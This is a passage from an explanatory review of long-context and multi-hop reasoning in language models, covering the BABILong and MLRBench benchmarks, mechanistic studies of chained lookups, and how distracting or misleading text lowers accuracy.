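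Kuratov and colleagues also tested the effect of position directly by placing all the facts of a QA1 story in one quarter of the input and varying which quarter. GPT-4-Turbo performed worst when the facts were around the middle. A model that used only the first tenth of its input would not be expected to show this pattern.

The percentage also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Each tested length is roughly double the last, so GPT-4's true limit on QA1 is between 16K and 32K tokens, or 12.5% to 25% of its window. A lower pass mark would raise every share. The task matters even more. On QA2, every model's share is close to zero because none was satisfactory with any book text, and on QA3 the calculation gives no figure. Doubling a model's advertised window without changing its scores would halve its share.

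### More hops or more facts?

As in bAbI, tasks with more hops also have more facts, so a drop in accuracy from QA1 to QA3 may come from either.

The QA2 sample in the paper shows how the two interact. John goes to the garden, picks up an apple, puts it down, picks it up again and finally discards it, while three other people walk through the house. Only two of the story's roughly twenty facts are needed, John's arrival in the garden and his discarding the apple. But to be sure of the answer, a model also has to check every later sentence for John's name to confirm that he never left the garden in between, and each added fact is another place where this check can go wrong.

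QA5 stories run to 126 facts, nearly twice as many as QA2's, but their questions need only one supporting fact, and the median score was 80%, against 64% on QA2. Having many facts was therefore not enough to make the models fail, and the second hop probably adds difficulty. This evidence is weak, because asking who gave an apple to whom differs from asking where the apple is in more than the number of hops. A clean test would hold the number of facts fixed and change only the hops, which the bAbI stories don't allow.

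Comparing scores within a single task is cleaner, because the stories are of the same kind and only book text makes the input longer. A drop in score from 0K to 64K on QA1 should therefore reflect the book text. But *Voltic* reports that some QA3 stories take up to 1,252 tokens before any book text is added, while a 1K input has 896 to 1,057 tokens including the instructions. The longest stories therefore cannot fit into a 1K input. The released sets for different lengths do not contain exactly the same questions, so a small difference between 0K and 1K on QA3 may come from easier or harder stories.

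### Comparison with a test of general knowledge

Kuratov and colleagues also compared models' BABILong scores with their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge with questions of at most about 1,000 tokens. At 0K, models that did well on MMLU also tended to do well on BABILong. The correlation weakened as book text was added, falling to 0.455 at 64K. RULER is another long-input benchmark, which hides items such as numbers and single words in the text. Its scores stayed closely correlated with MMLU scores at every length, at 0.910 for 64K.

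The BABILong paper interprets the drop in correlation as a sign that the benchmark detects differences between models that a knowledge test misses, and does so from about 2K tokens, whereas RULER needs at least 128K. This fits the results for individual models, some of which did well on short stories and very badly on long ones. But part of the drop could be noise. Scores beyond 32K come from 100 questions per task, and when many models score near the bottom, small random differences change their ranking. Either effect would lower the correlation even if longer stories tested nothing new.

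### Limitations

Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They tried only two kinds of background text, PG19 and Wikipedia, and other text might give different results. The PG19 books are more than a century old, and the questions may not reflect the reasoning people need in practice. The prompts may not have been the best ones for each model. bAbI also has a small vocabulary, so the same few names and objects keep recurring, and a model trained on the tasks can learn to spot the relevant sentences by their words. The distractor facts use the same vocabulary, which partly offsets this.

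The BABILong paper also describes generated benchmarks as immune to leakage into training data. That is true of newly generated stories, but the released test set reuses bAbI's test stories, public since 2015, and mixes them with books that are free online. A model may have seen both in training, though not in that combination.

Another objection is that the stories are too easy to find. "Sandra journeyed to the garden" is out of place in a Victorian essay, so a model might locate the facts by their style alone. Kuratov and colleagues accept that the facts are easy to tell apart from the books, but say the difficulty lies in choosing among the facts. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, regard the mismatch as a flaw. In their benchmark, LongBioBench, both the relevant facts and the surrounding text come from invented biographies,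 so style doesn't reveal which sentences matter. They found that mismatched facts were easier to retrieve than matching ones as the tasks became harder. Three of their eighteen models scored above 85% on the tasks that mainly require finding information, but the best score on the reasoning tasks was 66.5%. The gap between finding facts and combining them therefore did not depend on BABILong's mismatch between stories and books.

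### MLRBench and other languages

BABILong is only in English. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026) presents MLRBench, a version in English, German, Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. It uses seven bAbI tasks and has 1,000 questions per language, each at eight context lengths from the bare story to 128K tokens.

Another experiment replaced the book text with three other kinds of background. Two were chosen to resemble the story and the question, so that the facts would stand out less. GPT-4 wrote one of these in the style of bAbI sentences, and the other came from a public collection of articles. The third kind was random characters. At lengths from 2K to 12K, accuracy averaged 72% with GPT-4's passages, 74% with the articles and 75% with random characters, so background that resembled the facts lowered accuracy by at most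 three points.

Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows its accuracy at 16K and 128K tokens when it was told to reason step by step.

| Language | One-fact questions | Fact-chaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76%, then 42% | 30%, then 8% |
| Spanish | 69%, then 32% | 12%, then 9% |
| Vietnamese | 66%, then 22% | 16%, then 7% |
| Arabic | 58%, then 14% | 31%, then 5% |
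| Hindi | 56%, then 25% | 9%, then 1% |
| German | 53%, then 25% | 20%, then 8% |
| Chinese | 51%, then 22% | 20%, then 10% |

English was best on one-fact questions but had no clear lead on chained facts, because the model did badly in every language. At 128K, all seven scores were below the 17% expected from random guessing among six places, so the model was probably not guessing among the places in the story. It may have repeatedly picked the wrong place, such as the object's current location, or given no place at all.

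Step-by-step prompting helped only on shorter inputs. Averaged over all tasks and languages, models scored 59.8% with it on the stories without book text, against 51.3% with a plain question. At 128K tokens, they scored 25.3% with it and 31.7% with a plain question.

Some of the differences between languages may come from the translation. Hengle and colleagues replaced the names with ones common in each language, then ran the sentences through Google Translate one at a time, without human translators. An earlier version of the paper, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), includes one story in all seven languages, and some of the translations contain errors. In the Spanish version, "picked up the football there" has become "learned to play football there", so the story no longer says that someone picked up the ball. In the Chinese version, Mary's name changes halfway through. The Chinese story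 and its answer key also use different words for "hallway", the expected answer, and the Arabic version has the same mismatch. Since a reply counts as correct only if it contains the expected answer in one of the seven languages, a model that copied the right word from the Chinese story would get no credit. It is unknown how common such errors are across the whole set, but they make the low Chinese scores hard to trust.

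MLRBench also reports a context-use figure, "less than 30%", but calculates it differently from BABILong. Hengle and colleagues take the best average accuracy on the bare stories, 59.8%, and accept any length at which accuracy stays within 30% of it, which puts the pass mark at about 42%. With prompting alone, the model stayed above this mark up to 16K tokens, an eighth of its 128K window. With retrieval, it reached 32K, a quarter. The MLRBench and BABILong context-use figures cannot be compared, because by BABILong's 85% standard the model would have failed on average even without background text.

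Smaller tests with Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B in English, Chinese and Hindi showed the same decline with prompt length. All three models are small. Hengle and colleagues left out larger commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude because running the long prompts would have cost too much.

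## Why do models fail when the input is only a few sentences long?

Many models failed BABILong's two-fact questions even without any added book text, so part of the difficulty must come from chaining the facts. To answer without writing out steps, a model has to make two lookups in the right order during a single pass through its layers. In experiments, small networks learned to guess among the plausible answers well before they learned to make both lookups. Stories like bAbI's are harder still because later statements can cancel earlier ones.

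### Two lookups in one pass

In the birth-year example, the input ends with "Bob was born in the year of". An earlier sentence links Bob to Ann, and another gives Ann's birth year, 1987. Attention can find these sentences because it works like a search. The token doing the searching forms a query vector *q*. Every token *j* up to that point has a key vector *k*ⱼ and a value vector *v*ⱼ, and the search returns a weighted average of the values:

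output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ)

A search for Bob can find the word "Ann" only if the vector for "Ann" already contains information about "Bob". Likewise, the vector for "1987" must contain information about "Ann". An early layer can add this information by copying it between words in the same sentence. The last token can then search for Bob and retrieve Ann, before searching for Ann and retrieving 1987.

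One attention step cannot do both searches. Suppose the link sentence tied Bob to Carl instead of Ann. The right answer would change from 1987 to 1962, but the last token's query would still contain only Bob. The keys of the three years would not change either, because the years come before the link sentence. Attention would therefore divide its weight among the years exactly as before. Extra attention heads (parallel searches within a layer) don't help because they all start from the same information, so the search for Ann has to happen in a later layer.

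A network could also combine the facts earlier. On reading that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, it could look up Ann's birth year, 1987, and leave only one search for the last line. This still takes two searches in sequence, and the network would have to do it for every pair of people, since the last line could name any of them.

### What a competing chain does

Guo and colleagues tested these lookups on Llama2-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They wrote six templates about family, geography, biology and time zones, and filled them with randomly chosen names. A family prompt looks like this:

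- Lucy is the mother of Emma.
- Emma is the mother of Kate.
- Grace is the mother of Anna.
- Anna is the mother of Sarah.
- Therefore, Lucy is the grandmother of

The answer is Kate. The chain from Grace to Sarah is a distraction, and without it the model usually completed the prompt correctly. Adding one such chain cut the probability of the right name by about half, with a similar drop across the templates. With up to five chains in the prompt, the right name was about as probable as the name at the end of any one distracting chain.

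As with the birth years, success without distractions proves little, because Kate is then the only name that could sensibly finish the sentence.

Guo and colleagues describe the behaviour as nearly uniform guessing. Their figures are averages over many prompts, so they are also consistent with other behaviour, such as always choosing the chain stated last. Either way, the name in the question had almost no influence on which chain the model picked.

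The base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B when there was one distracting chain. With more chains, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured the right name somewhat, while OLMo-7B did worse. More pretraining does not quickly remove the problem. In Allen-Zhu's birth-year test, which has two competing chains, even models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens did not reliably beat guessing.

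Competing chains also lower scores on longer, more natural questions. *CRiT-QA* (2026) adds one false chain for each hop in a question, branching off at that hop. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.8 out of 100 on two-hop questions to 36.5 on four-hop questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 52.8 to 36.1. The number of hops and the number of false chains increase together, so the design does not separate their effects.

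### How a small network moved from guessing to chaining

To find out how models guess, Guo and colleagues trained a Transformer small enough to analyse in detail, with three layers and one attention head per layer. They reduced the sentences to pairs of symbols, so that "A B" stands for "A is the mother of B". Every input contained five two-link chains, mixed together, followed by the first symbol of one chain. The network had to output the last symbol of that chain. The symbols changed roles in every input, so memorising pairs would not help.

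Over roughly the first 400 training steps, the network learned to spread its probability evenly over the five chain ends, so it was right about a fifth of the time. It made little further progress until about step 800, when its accuracy jumped to 100%.

Guo and colleagues then worked out what each layer did before and after the jump. Skipping the parts of the network that process each token separately caused almost no loss of accuracy, so the model was solving the task mainly through attention. The table describes the two methods using the family example.

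| Layer | Guessing (around step 400) | Chaining (after the jump) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each child's token copies the mother's name | Each child's token copies the mother's name |
| 2 | Each child's token collects an even mix of all the mothers named so far | The last token, Lucy, finds the child whose mother is Lucy and copies "Emma" |
| 3 | The last token collects an even mix of all the children | The last token finds the child whose mother is Emma and outputs "Kate" |

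The guessing method works by elimination. Emma, Kate, Anna and Sarah all appear as children, but Emma and Anna also appear as mothers, so only Kate and Sarah can be ends of chains. In the network, each child's token raises the score of its own name and lowers the scores of the mothers named before it. Emma's score rises for her role as a child and falls for her role as a mother, and these changes cancel out, while Kate's and Sarah's scores only rise.

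Measurements from the third layer fit this account. At step 400, the token for a chain's end raised its own score by 7.14 on average and lowered the scores of earlier bridge entities by 1.55. It changed the scores of later bridge entities by only −0.02, which shows that the subtraction depended on the current input. The copying in layer 1 was still diffuse at this stage.

Elimination does not use the fact that the question is about Lucy, so it can narrow the answer to Kate or Sarah but cannot choose between them. A network that relies on elimination can therefore read every sentence correctly and still score exactly at chance.

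After the jump, the network did an initial copying step and then made one lookup per layer. Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism, and a chain of *k* hops would need *k* + 1 layers. Earlier theoretical work had proposed a method in which the network looks up each chain's starting point from its end before the question arrives. That method needs fewer layers for long chains, but the small network did not learn it. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) cites a proof that the depth of a recurrent network must grow in proportion to the number of hops unless the network has a very large memory.

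### A three-parameter model of the jump

Guo and colleagues suspected that elimination produced the slow early progress and that sequential lookup produced the jump. To test this, they built a model of sequential lookup alone, with three adjustable numbers. The strength of the copying in layer 1 is *α*, the strength of the search for the bridge entity is *β*, and the strength of the search for the end of the chain is *γ*. The share of attention that falls on an item with score *u*, when *M* other items score zero, is

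*S*(*u*, *M*) = *e*ᵘ / (*e*ᵘ + *M*)

The three layers then become three linked equations, in which *N* stands for the amount of competing text:

- *w*₁ = *S*(*α*, *N*)
- *w*₂ = *S*(*β* *w*₁, 2*N*)
- *w*₃ = *S*(*γ* *w*₁*w*₂, 2*N*)

Here *w*₁ measures how much of the mother's name reaches the child's token, *w*₂ how much of the bridge entity reaches the last token, and *w*₃ how much of the right answer reaches the last token. Training adjusts *α*, *β* and *γ* to raise *w*₃.

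The delay occurs because the three strengths are multiplied together and all start near zero. For inputs of length *N* = 23, *w*₁ starts at about 4% and *w*₂ at about 2%, so the effect of *γ* is multiplied by less than a thousandth. Improving one step brings almost no benefit while the other two are weak. Once all three have grown a little, each makes the others more useful, and they rise together.

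In simulation, the model's error stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. It lacked the real network's gradual early improvement, as expected, because the simulation left out elimination. The result only partly supports the idea that the jump comes from sequential lookup, because Guo and colleagues built that mechanism into the equations. It shows that sequential lookup is enough to produce a jump, but other mechanisms might also produce one.

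### What a little training did to Llama2-7B

The results from the small network suggested that if Llama2-7B was stuck at the guessing stage, a little training on the task should push it into sequential lookup, which works for any number of distracting chains. Guo and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps, with four prompts per step, on 1,000 prompts that each contained one relevant and one distracting chain. The trained model gave the right name a high probability even with five chains in the prompt, though it had trained on only two.

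Llama2-7B therefore had enough layers for the task, but pretraining had not taught it to use them this way. The evidence about its inner workings is indirect. Guo and colleagues traced attention in the three-layer network and only tested Llama2-7B's answers, which don't show how it chains facts, since a different method could also handle extra distractions.

### Other small networks and larger models

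Another small network went through a similar sequence of stages. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer Transformer on short programs with lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j". The network has to give the value of the variable named on the last line by following a chain of one to four assignments and ignoring irrelevant ones. Its accuracy started at about 12%, close to chance among ten digits, then rose to 56%, when the network mostly answered with the number on the first or second line. That shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Much later in training, accuracy passed 99% on chains of every length.

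Wu and colleagues traced the mechanism by patching, which means replacing part of a network's internal activity with the activity from a slightly different input and checking whether the answer changes. They found that attention heads in successive layers moved the value along the chain from one assignment to the next. The network also kept using its early shortcut, sending the answer to a multi-step program straight to the output when it was on the first line.

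The best evidence on larger models comes from *A Implies B* (2024), a study of Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical problem states that P or Q implies R and that S implies T, then gives the truth values of P, Q and S. To determine whether R is true, the model must find the rule about R and ignore the one about T. The three models wrote a correct proof 70% to 86% of the time.

In Gemma-2-9B, patching pointed to 13 attention heads in four groups. The first group located the rule in question, the second moved that information to the position where the answer starts, the third read the relevant facts, and the fourth picked the answer. These heads alone reproduced 94% of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, and removing any one group eliminated most of that preference. The other two models had similar groups, though more of the computation in Gemma-2-27B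 ran in parallel.

This resembles sequential lookup, but findings from small networks may not apply to pretrained models. Three-layer Transformers trained on the same problem solved it almost perfectly but did so differently, working out part of the answer by the second layer. The pretrained models did little until they reached the question.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar division of roles between layers in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Facts mattered mainly in the early layers, logical expressions in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. In two-step problems, the models also used the fact tokens again in the late layers. On true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, Qwen3-8B got 87% right when the facts came before the expressions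 and 74% when they came after. Chen and colleagues traced only problems that the models answered correctly, so we can learn little from their results about why models fail.

Much larger models can reliably chain two stated facts if each step has only one possible continuation. With written reasoning switched off, the three open models that Detkov and colleagues tested did this without error, but they did far worse on networks of links. In the network test, the prompt lists the connections among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points, and the model has to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models were right 99% to 100% of the time when asked for a direct neighbour, but only 9% to 40% of the time when asked for a point two steps away. A random choice would be right about 14% of the time.

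Branching probably explains much of the difference. A point in these networks has three neighbours on average, so the first lookup returns several bridge entities. The model must also rule out points that are themselves direct neighbours. Sequential lookup, as Guo and colleagues describe it, carries a single bridge entity forward and has no obvious way to do this.

### When the second step departs from the training pattern

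Networks can also fail because they have never used a particular fact as the second step of a chain. The clearest experiments involve memorised facts, mostly in small networks. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer Transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions built from only 95% of them. The network learned the other 5% as separate facts, never in a chain.

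The network later answered new two-hop questions correctly when a held-out fact came first in the chain. When a held-out fact came second, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training lasted, even though the network could state each fact individually.

Patching showed that the lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly in both cases. The failure occurred in the upper layers. For a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. For a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up a new fact about the bridge entity. Training had required this lookup for the 95% but never for the rest.

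*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. Removing certain facts from the second position in the training chains made the network fail on new questions that needed them there, though it could still use those facts in the first position.

Several changes reduce the failure. Zhang and colleagues reused the lower layers as the upper ones, so that the same layers handled both steps. This raised accuracy on chains with a held-out second fact to 84–97%, or 66–79% when the facts were in ordinary language. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) instead added trivial training examples in which an entity maps to itself, which teaches the network to treat a name it has worked out like the same name in its input.

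These results may not carry over to facts stated in the prompt. Any layer can look those facts up with attention, so a model doesn't need a second copy stored in a higher layer. Large models may also recall memorised facts in a less orderly way than small ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that a strict layer-by-layer account of recall cannot easily explain why writing out intermediate steps helps so much. The lesson that probably does carry over is that matching a name in the prompt is a separate skill from matching a name held in the model's internal activity. Ordinary text may give a model much more practice at the first.

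### When the facts change

Facts can stop being true in bAbI stories, unlike in the birth-year and family tests. People move and objects change hands, so several sentences may mention the same name while only one is still current. The first three sentences below are a task 2 (QA2) story from Weston and colleagues, and the next three are an invented continuation.

| Sentence | Where the football is | Last place mentioned |
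|---|---|---|
| 1. John is in the playground. | Not yet known | Playground |
| 2. John picked up the football. | Playground | Playground |
| 3. Bob went to the kitchen. | Playground | Kitchen |
| 4. John went to the garden. | Garden | Garden |
| 5. John dropped the football. | Garden | Garden |
| 6. John went to the office. | Garden | Office |

After sentence 3, a model that picks the last place mentioned answers "kitchen", which is wrong because Bob doesn't have the football. A model correctly answers "playground" if it first looks up who has the football, which is John, and then where John is.

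After sentence 6, the same two lookups are no longer enough. The office is both the last place mentioned and John's latest location, but he left the football in the garden. Three sentences give John's location, and a search for "John" matches them all equally well. The model has to find the last one before he dropped the football, so it must match on order as well as on names.

Transformers seem to track order, at least in part. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that a model labels the characters, objects and states in a short story by order of appearance, then uses the labels to retrieve the state for a given character and object. These labels show which statements belong together, but a model must also detect when a later event has made one of them out of date.

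*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how models handle such changes. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a question about one box. Most of the analysis used CodeLlama-13B, with checks on Llama-3.1-70B.

The model might have updated a record of what every box held as it read, much as the Recurrent Entity Network did with bAbI. Tang and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. At the end of the prompt, the probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question almost 90% of the time (chance is about 50%), but they could tell which box an arbitrary object was in less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). The model was gathering the information it needed only once it knew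 which box the question was about.

This late gathering makes removal fragile. When a prompt says to take the jar out of Box 2, the model attaches a "removed" mark to the jar, regardless of the box. That works as long as there is only one jar and nobody puts it back. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which this would fail and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone.

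| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the prompt removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark inside the model restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the mark caused them. It helped less when the object had been put back, probably because the model must also work out which event came last. bAbI stories often require this, since people repeatedly pick things up and drop them. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed when the object had been put back, so the larger model appears to handle the order of events much better.

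Outdated facts can cause errors even when a question needs only one lookup. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a stream of updates to as many as 46 items and asked for the latest value of each. This should be easy, because the answer is always the last value stated for that item, but the earlier values interfered. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared this interference with the reverse, in which newer values disrupt the recall of older ones. Older values interfered more in all 39 models tested, and more than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

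## What does irrelevant text add to the difficulty?

Lengthening an input moves the supporting facts away from each other and from the question, puts some of them in the middle of the text, and may add sentences that resemble the answer. Eventually the input is also longer than the texts the model trained on. BABILong's length curves combine most of these changes. Experiments that vary them separately suggest that misleading passages lower performance the most for their length, and that a fact's position matters more than its distance from the next fact. Unrelated prose also lowers performance, by an amount that depends heavily on the type of model.

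### Five birth years in Wikipedia text

Allen-Zhu's 1-hop-L is a simple test of how unrelated text affects a model, and it uses the same kind of sentence as the two-hop birth-year question. The input states five people's birth years in sentences such as "Ann Reed was born in the year of 1987." The model then has to complete "Answer me: Ann Reed was born in the year of". L tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separate the statements, and only L varies. Chance accuracy is 20%.

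The question is always about the first person. The last person's year is closest to the question, so a model could copy it without matching any name. An answer counts as correct if the right year appears in the first ten tokens the model writes.

The test covered Transformers and three families of linear models at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all pretrained on a trillion tokens. It included versions of each design with and without Canon layers, which let a token draw information directly from the three tokens before it. With no background text, all 24 configurations scored between 99.1% and 100%. The table gives the results at 8 billion parameters as the amount of background text grew.

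| Background text (L) | Transformers, 8B | Linear models, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | above 97% | 68.2% at best |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% at best | 50.2% at best |

Smaller linear models lost accuracy sooner. At 1.3 billion parameters, the weakest linear model scored 72.5% with 500 background tokens, less than a page of text, while every Transformer stayed at 99.5% or more. On the two-hop version, the same 500 tokens mostly erased the 8B Transformers' small lead over guessing.

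In the 4,000-token row, the statements and the question come on top of the background text, so the whole prompt can exceed the 4,096-token window on which all the 8B models trained. The 2,000-token row is a cleaner comparison, and the gap there is already about 30 points. Standard tests did not show this gap. One 8B linear model slightly outscored a Transformer on an average of 13 knowledge and commonsense benchmarks, 67.9 to 67.1, but with 2,000 background tokens it found the birth year 68.2% of the time, against the Transformer's 98.2%.

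### Why memory size is an unlikely cause

A linear model's fixed-size state is evidently large enough to hold five names and five years. The 8B models answered almost every question when L was zero, and the state in each of their 32 layers holds about a million numbers (256 for each of 4,096 dimensions). Earlier work proved that a fixed-size state limits how much text a model can copy, but that limit matters for long lists such as phone books.

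In Allen-Zhu's explanation, a linear model has to learn to keep all five pairs intact in its state while it reads Wikipedia text, because the question comes last, whereas a Transformer never needs to do this. Linear models might still learn it with much longer training or better data. We also can't tell from the scores whether a model failed to store a birth year or failed to read it back.

### Why needle tests miss the gap

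For comparison, Allen-Zhu used RULER's single-needle test, with needles such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041". With 500 tokens of text, all 24 configurations scored at least 99.4%. Two of the 8B linear models scored 100% on one version at 8,000 tokens, about twice the length of their training texts.

The needle is easy for a recurrent model to keep because a sentence about a magic number stands out in an essay, which gives the model a strong signal to store it. A birth year in a Wikipedia passage gives no such signal, since biographies are full of them. 1-hop-L also has four distractor facts, while the single-needle test has none. Those distractors cause almost no errors by themselves, as the scores at L = 0 show, but they may cause more once background text separates them.

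Linear models do not always score well on needle tests. In *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), Mamba-2 and another linear design did poorly on a needle test even at lengths within their training range. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), which compared 3-billion-parameter models prepared for 128K tokens, a Transformer with full attention scored far higher than the other designs on RULER's three needle tasks. A low needle score is therefore informative about recall, but a perfect score is not very informative.

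RULER also has harder tasks, and *REALHOP* (2026) lists multi-hop tracing among them. NoLiMa, a set of 58 needle-question pairs, makes needles less conspicuous in another way, by removing the words they share with the question. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a needle stating that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, so searching for matching words does not help.

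The best recent models handle the one-hop version well. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tests models on a task based on NoLiMa, in which they must answer correctly and cite the supporting sentence. A Gemini 3 model scored 100% at every length up to a million characters. GPT-4.1 fell to 81% at a million, and o3-mini to 31% at 500,000. The two-hop questions were significantly harder, though the Gemini 3 model again did best.

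### Past the training window

Text longer than anything in training is a separate problem, and models can fail abruptly on it. With 5,000 background tokens, Allen-Zhu's plain Transformers scored between 0% and 2.6% on 1-hop-L. Guessing among the five stated years would score about 20%, so the models were no longer choosing among those years. Transformers with Canon layers scored 26.7% to 70.2%. However, they also used a different position encoding, the signal that gives a Transformer each token's position, and applied it to only a quarter of the dimensions in each attention head. Either the Canon layers or the change in position encoding may account for the difference.

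Linear models have no explicit position encoding and declined more gradually. The best of them beat the plain Transformers at 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, although they were well behind at 2,000. A ranking of designs can therefore reverse once inputs exceed the training length, and a test that goes past that length measures something other than the ability to ignore irrelevant text. In *Forgetting Transformer*, models trained on more tokens often did worse beyond their training length, possibly because they had adapted too closely to it.

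### A few misleading passages do most of the damage

The Wikipedia text in 1-hop-L is unrelated to the question. Passages on the same topic as the question are more distracting. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how much of this distraction a model can tolerate. They kept the input at a fixed length, up to 128K tokens, and varied the share of misleading passages. They found these passages by keyword search of Wikipedia and used a language model to remove any that contained the answer. The rest of the input was either random Wikipedia passages or repetitions of "The grass is green. The sky is blue."

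On question sets such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, accuracy dropped steeply as the share of misleading passages rose from zero to 10%, then declined only slightly up to 100%. For Qwen2.5-7B on one question set at 128K tokens, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if every misleading passage did equal harm. The pattern was common across models and question sets, but in some conditions the first 10% did no further harm.

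Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with attention's exponential weights. Suppose the right passage outscores an unrelated passage by a margin *u* and a misleading one by a smaller margin *h*. With *N* tokens of distracting text, of which a share *p* is misleading, the weight on the right passage is

1 / (1 + *D*), where *D* is proportional to *N* × [(1 − *p*) exp(−*u*) + *p* exp(−*h*)]

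In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention heads that do most of the retrieval gave margins of about 7 to 10 for *u* and 2 to 3 for *h*. The average gap between *u* and *h* was 5.83, and exp(5.83) is about 340, so one misleading token competes as strongly as 340 unrelated tokens. When 10% of the irrelevant text is misleading, that 10% accounts for about 97% of the competition. Raising the misleading share from 0% to 10% multiplies *D* by about 35, while raising it from 10% to 100% multiplies *D* by only about another 10.

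The formula also contains the length *N*, so more text of any kind dilutes attention. Gao and colleagues tested this by cutting inputs from 131K to 27K tokens, removing mainly misleading passages in one case and mainly random ones in the other. Down to 47K tokens, both methods improved accuracy by nearly the same amount, so the gain came from the shorter input. Accuracy diverged only at the end, when misleading text made up 3% of the first input and 97% of the second. Removing misleading passages therefore helps little more than shortening the input by other means, unless nearly all of them are removed.

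Two smaller results are further evidence that resemblance matters. In *UNREAL* (2026), passages retrieved by search lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the number grew. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models in 2025 while holding task difficulty constant, and found that performance changed unevenly as inputs grew. Gao and colleagues cite Chroma's report for the finding that distractors do more harm in longer inputs. Chroma benefits commercially when models need outside help to find information, as The Decoder points out in *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*.

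### False chains in multi-hop questions

A distractor in a multi-hop question can resemble one fact or a whole chain of facts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) built false chains for HotpotQA by changing one detail of the question. One question asks for the capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The supporting paragraphs name the arena and give its capacity. Two invented paragraphs state that the team played its *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena and that this arena holds 4,500 people. A model that overlooks the word "home" follows the false chain and wrongly answers 4,500.

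The invented paragraphs replaced irrelevant ones and were slightly shorter on average, so length cannot explain the lower scores. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7, Mixtral from 68.1 to 48.4, and Llama-2-70B from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points with four invented paragraphs in the input. An older attack, which added paragraphs that merely shared words with the question, had no effect on the Llama and Mixtral models.

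The two Llama models and Mixtral scored 3 to 8 points lower when the irrelevant paragraphs formed a complete false chain than when they came from different chains, so part of the harm comes from the chain itself. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher with the complete false chain.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, placed distractor documents between the document that names the bridge entity and the document that holds the answer. Their questions came from HotpotQA, and the two documents were sometimes in different languages. Gemma-3-27B scored lower as the number of distractors increased, and distractors on the same topic as the first hop lowered scores more than random ones. Scores were also consistently lower when the document with the answer came before the one with the bridge entity.

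The order effect fits the account of chained lookups. When the bridge entity comes first, the model can identify it before reading the second document. In the reverse order, the model reads the answer before the bridge entity that makes it relevant, and has to look back.

This evidence is narrow, however, because Meng and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly while getting the first sub-question wrong. Since the model had already answered these questions correctly, almost any disturbance will lower the score, and its reasoning on them may be unusually fragile. The comparison between related and random distractors is more trustworthy, because both were added to the same questions.

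### Position or distance?

Inserting distractors between two facts also moves them apart, so a drop in scores could come from the distance alone. Some earlier work concluded that scores fall steadily with distance. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) challenged this in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* by moving the supporting documents around within an input of constant size.

Each input had 18 documents, two of them supporting. Zhang and colleagues divided the input into thirds. They first kept both supporting documents in the same third and varied the gap between them from one to five places, then put the two in different thirds. The questions came from MuSiQue, which builds multi-hop questions about Wikipedia by joining simpler ones, and from NeoQA, which uses invented news events.

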